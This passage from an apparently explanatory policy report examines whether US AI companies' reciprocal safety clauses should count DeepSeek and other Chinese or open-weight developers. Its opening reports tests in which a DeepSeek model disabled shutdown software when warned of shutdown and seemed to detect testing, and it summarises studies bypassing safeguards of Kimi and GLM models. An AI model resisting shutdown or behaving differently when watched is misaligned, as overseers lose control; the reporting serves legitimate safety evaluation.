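The newest results concern a different danger, that of a model acting against its user's wishes. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran in October 2026. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones where it had a chance to use blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

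Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. The group took no money from DeepSeek and had no special access to the model. Public tests of a Chinese model by a Chinese safety group are unusual, and more of them would give rivals better evidence about one another.

Models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, also have safeguards that are easy to bypass. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when FAR.AI's researchers attacked it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's model between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected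 versions of Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, although their results for GLM-5.3 are close to what FAR.AI found for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models.

This is unusually good evidence for a firm with a lowering clause. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that another developer lacks comparable safeguards, and several outside groups have now shown how little protection these models have against deliberate misuse. There is much less evidence about DeepSeek's internal security and how it supervises its unreleased models.

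### What DeepSeek has promised

DeepSeek has not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known international pledge. Sixteen companies agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

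Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral signed, as did the Chinese company Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

In December 2024, DeepSeek joined 16 other companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, in signing safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety work and support research on advanced risks. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments, but they don't require a company to say in advance what level of risk would make it stop.

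DeepSeek is outside the Seoul commitments, but it has made safety pledges in China. Those pledges don't depend on what American companies do, so they have no reference class, and a careless American release would not weaken them. They also let DeepSeek decide how much testing is enough. FAR.AI's results suggest that it had done little about a trick that was already public.

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is easy to check, but it is a poor test of whether the company is careful enough for a firm to compare itself with. Counting only signatories would leave out DeepSeek but include Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that Anthropic's researchers could bypass most of the time. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral, another signatory, had published a safety framework by July 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

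### Why published weights are a different reference point

Most reciprocal clauses refer to developers, as if each had a level of safeguards that could go up or down. This works fairly well for a company that sells access to a closed model, because when the company improves its filters, they apply to everyone who uses the model afterward.

Improving a model after release works badly for a company that publishes weights, because the company can update the version it hosts but not the copies people have already downloaded. AISI also notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

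Suppose that in 2027 DeepSeek publishes a strict safety framework, and its next model has safeguards that score 70 on the scale from the worked example, where V4 Pro scores 10. A firm that counts developers would give DeepSeek a 70, but a firm that counts available models would still have to count V4 Pro, because copies of it remain on computers all over the world. Under a lowering clause based on available models, DeepSeek's reform would not raise the firm's floor.

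If DeepSeek's old models count against it forever, it has less reason to reform, at least as far as other companies' commitments are concerned. A matching clause should reward a developer for becoming careful, since its conduct can restore its rivals' duty to be careful too. It would make more sense to base the matching clause on a company's current conduct and the assessment of marginal risk on everything people can still download. None of the four American companies draws this distinction clearly.

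### Foreign and open-weight are separate tests

Being Chinese and publishing weights are separate issues, though people often treat them as one when discussing DeepSeek. Several Western companies also publish weights. The American company Thinking Machines released a large model called Inkling in July 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, as the investor Tunguz noted. The French company Mistral also publishes weights. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models and OpenAI published two models in 2025, although both keep their best models closed. Some Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have also kept some of their strongest models closed.

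A firm that counted only domestic rivals would leave out DeepSeek but include Thinking Machines. If it excluded open-weight developers, it would leave out both but still count a Chinese company with a closed model. A company can also change categories quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, so rivals could have treated Kimi K3 as a closed model for up to eleven days.

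A developer's nationality mainly affects who can make it improve. Congress could require Thinking Machines to test its next model, but it has no such power over DeepSeek. Publishing weights limits what anyone can do afterwards. Congress can't recall either Inkling or V4 Pro now that their weights are online.

### The four companies' clauses applied to DeepSeek

| Commitment | Does DeepSeek count? | Effect on the floor |
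|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead clause | Unclear: it depends on what "soon" means | Would end a duty to delay, but closer American rivals probably do so already |
| Anthropic's matching clause | Unclear, for the same reason | Would cancel the duty to match, leaving only Anthropic's own list |
| Anthropic's adoption clause | Yes | Can only raise it |
| Anthropic's rules on marginal risk | Yes, if Anthropic considers it "relevant" | Could help to justify going ahead with a risky model |
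| OpenAI's lowering clause | Unclear: one of its models must reach High or Critical | Could lower it, subject to four conditions |
| OpenAI's ordinary review before a release | Yes | Could lower it without those conditions |
| Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models | Yes, for abilities that DeepSeek's models share | Could make weaker protection acceptable |
| Google DeepMind's argument about wide adoption | Unclear: "relevant" has no definition | None directly, but it weakens the case for costly security |
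| Meta's main test | No | None |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" test | Unclear: Meta uses two baselines | Could move a model from Critical to High |

DeepSeek clearly counts as a rival in only a few rows, and two of those are informal reviews in which a company considers what else is available. Where DeepSeek's status is unclear, the reason is mostly capability filters and undefined words, and hardly at all its nationality.

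Anthropic's filter is difficult to apply to DeepSeek because it depends on future progress. If DeepSeek reaches the threshold for accelerated research eight months after Anthropic's announcement in November, that would be in the summer of 2027, and people would disagree about whether that counts as soon.

Whether DeepSeek counts as a rival matters more to the matching clause than to the lead clause. While OpenAI is close behind Anthropic, the lead clause imposes no delay either way. But if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and every other close American rival can show that they are careful, Anthropic must match them, provided DeepSeek doesn't count. DeepSeek alone could cancel that duty if it counted, because a developer that publishes its weights would struggle to meet Anthropic's test.

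For OpenAI, the question is whether any DeepSeek model has reached the High level. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology when it released the model in August 2025, and CAISI found that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 overall. That suggests V4 Pro could be High in biology too. But CAISI tested general science, not skill with biological weapons, so OpenAI would need to run its own tests to confirm this.

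OpenAI might have a better case for counting Z.ai than DeepSeek when it comes to hacking. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro only matched a model from the previous November. Z.ai's later models are even stronger. Someone who watched only DeepSeek because of its fame could miss the open-weight developer closest to triggering the clause.

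### The case for counting DeepSeek

An attacker can use any available model, wherever it comes from, and open-weight models can already do real damage. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself and concluded that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the same model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Both groups tested a model from Z.ai, not DeepSeek, but a rule that excluded DeepSeek for being foreign or open-weight would also exclude Z.ai.

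DeepSeek's models are also widely used. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most popular model on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Most of that use is surely harmless, but DeepSeek can't be dismissed for having few users, which is the usual objection to counting a careless outsider.

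A model's low price can partly make up for its weaker skills. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 97% of the time. Extra attempts only help if the model can succeed at all, and in a real attack early failures might alert the victim.

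### The case against counting it

A model that is months behind may lack the ability that makes the leading models dangerous. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects judged that it had cut the gap with the best American models to perhaps three to five months. The model ranked third on one broad index of ability. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested whether it could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never took full control. The best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 on average.

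If an American company had cited Kimi K3 that month to justify releasing its best hacking model without safeguards, it would have given attackers an ability they could not get from Kimi K3. Although the two models were close in general ability, the gap in hacking ability was large. A company that wants to cite DeepSeek should therefore have to show that DeepSeek's model creates the particular danger in question, not just that it ranks high on a general index.

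The delay before open-weight models catch up is also valuable. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. By Anthropic's account, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. If Anthropic had released its model more freely because it expected a similar open-weight one, defenders would have lost much of that head start.

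This objection stops applying once an open-weight model catches up. In April no open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview did, and by the end of September GLM-5.3 could. A company that still refused to take GLM-5.3 into account in October would have been ignoring an existing danger. But closed models had also advanced by then, and their newer abilities needed the same protection that Mythos Preview's had needed in the spring.

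The other worry is that companies could use DeepSeek as a convenient excuse. Measurements of the gap range from about three to ten months, depending on the test, so a company can cite four months when it wants to avoid a delay and eight when it wants to reassure the government that a delay would be safe.

American companies also have some control over the gap, because they can make distillation harder. If a company did little to stop DeepSeek from copying its models and then used DeepSeek's progress as an excuse to hurry, it would be partly responsible for that progress.

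Neither side's arguments support the same answer for every clause. DeepSeek's models should count in an assessment of any danger that tests show they create, and in a search for safeguards worth copying. There is a much weaker case for using DeepSeek as a reason to release a company from a promise to delay or to match other companies' safeguards, because that promise may protect people from abilities that DeepSeek's models don't have yet.

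### How Chinese researchers see reciprocity

To someone in Shanghai, an American laboratory can look like an untrustworthy rival. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University, examines the Anthropic Institute's June statement about a conditional slowdown. It agrees that such a pause would need both the United States and China, but doubts that either would take part, because governments treat rapid progress in AI as a matter of national security and none is inclined to restrain itself.

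The Fudan researchers complain that outsiders can't see what American companies are doing, which is the same complaint Americans make about Chinese companies. In May the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified military networks. A Chinese inspector could not check such work. The researchers also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use one of Anthropic's models, including for offensive hacking. They think this makes the company's call for a worldwide pause less persuasive.

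They also doubted that Anthropic was willing to slow down, since it had just released two powerful models and had only vaguely promised to join a pause. Anthropic later delayed training for six weeks, which is some evidence against that view.

The Fudan researchers' broadest objection is that no agreement could include all the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups that also develop AI. This is a good argument against a pause that requires everyone to take part, but it is less convincing against one limited to the few companies with enough computing power to train the most capable models. The chip rule suggests that such companies are easier to find than the researchers allow.

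The analysis comes from one university research office and doesn't represent the views of DeepSeek or the Chinese government. Still, it suggests that an American promise to slow down if China does would face the same doubts in China as a Chinese promise does in Washington.
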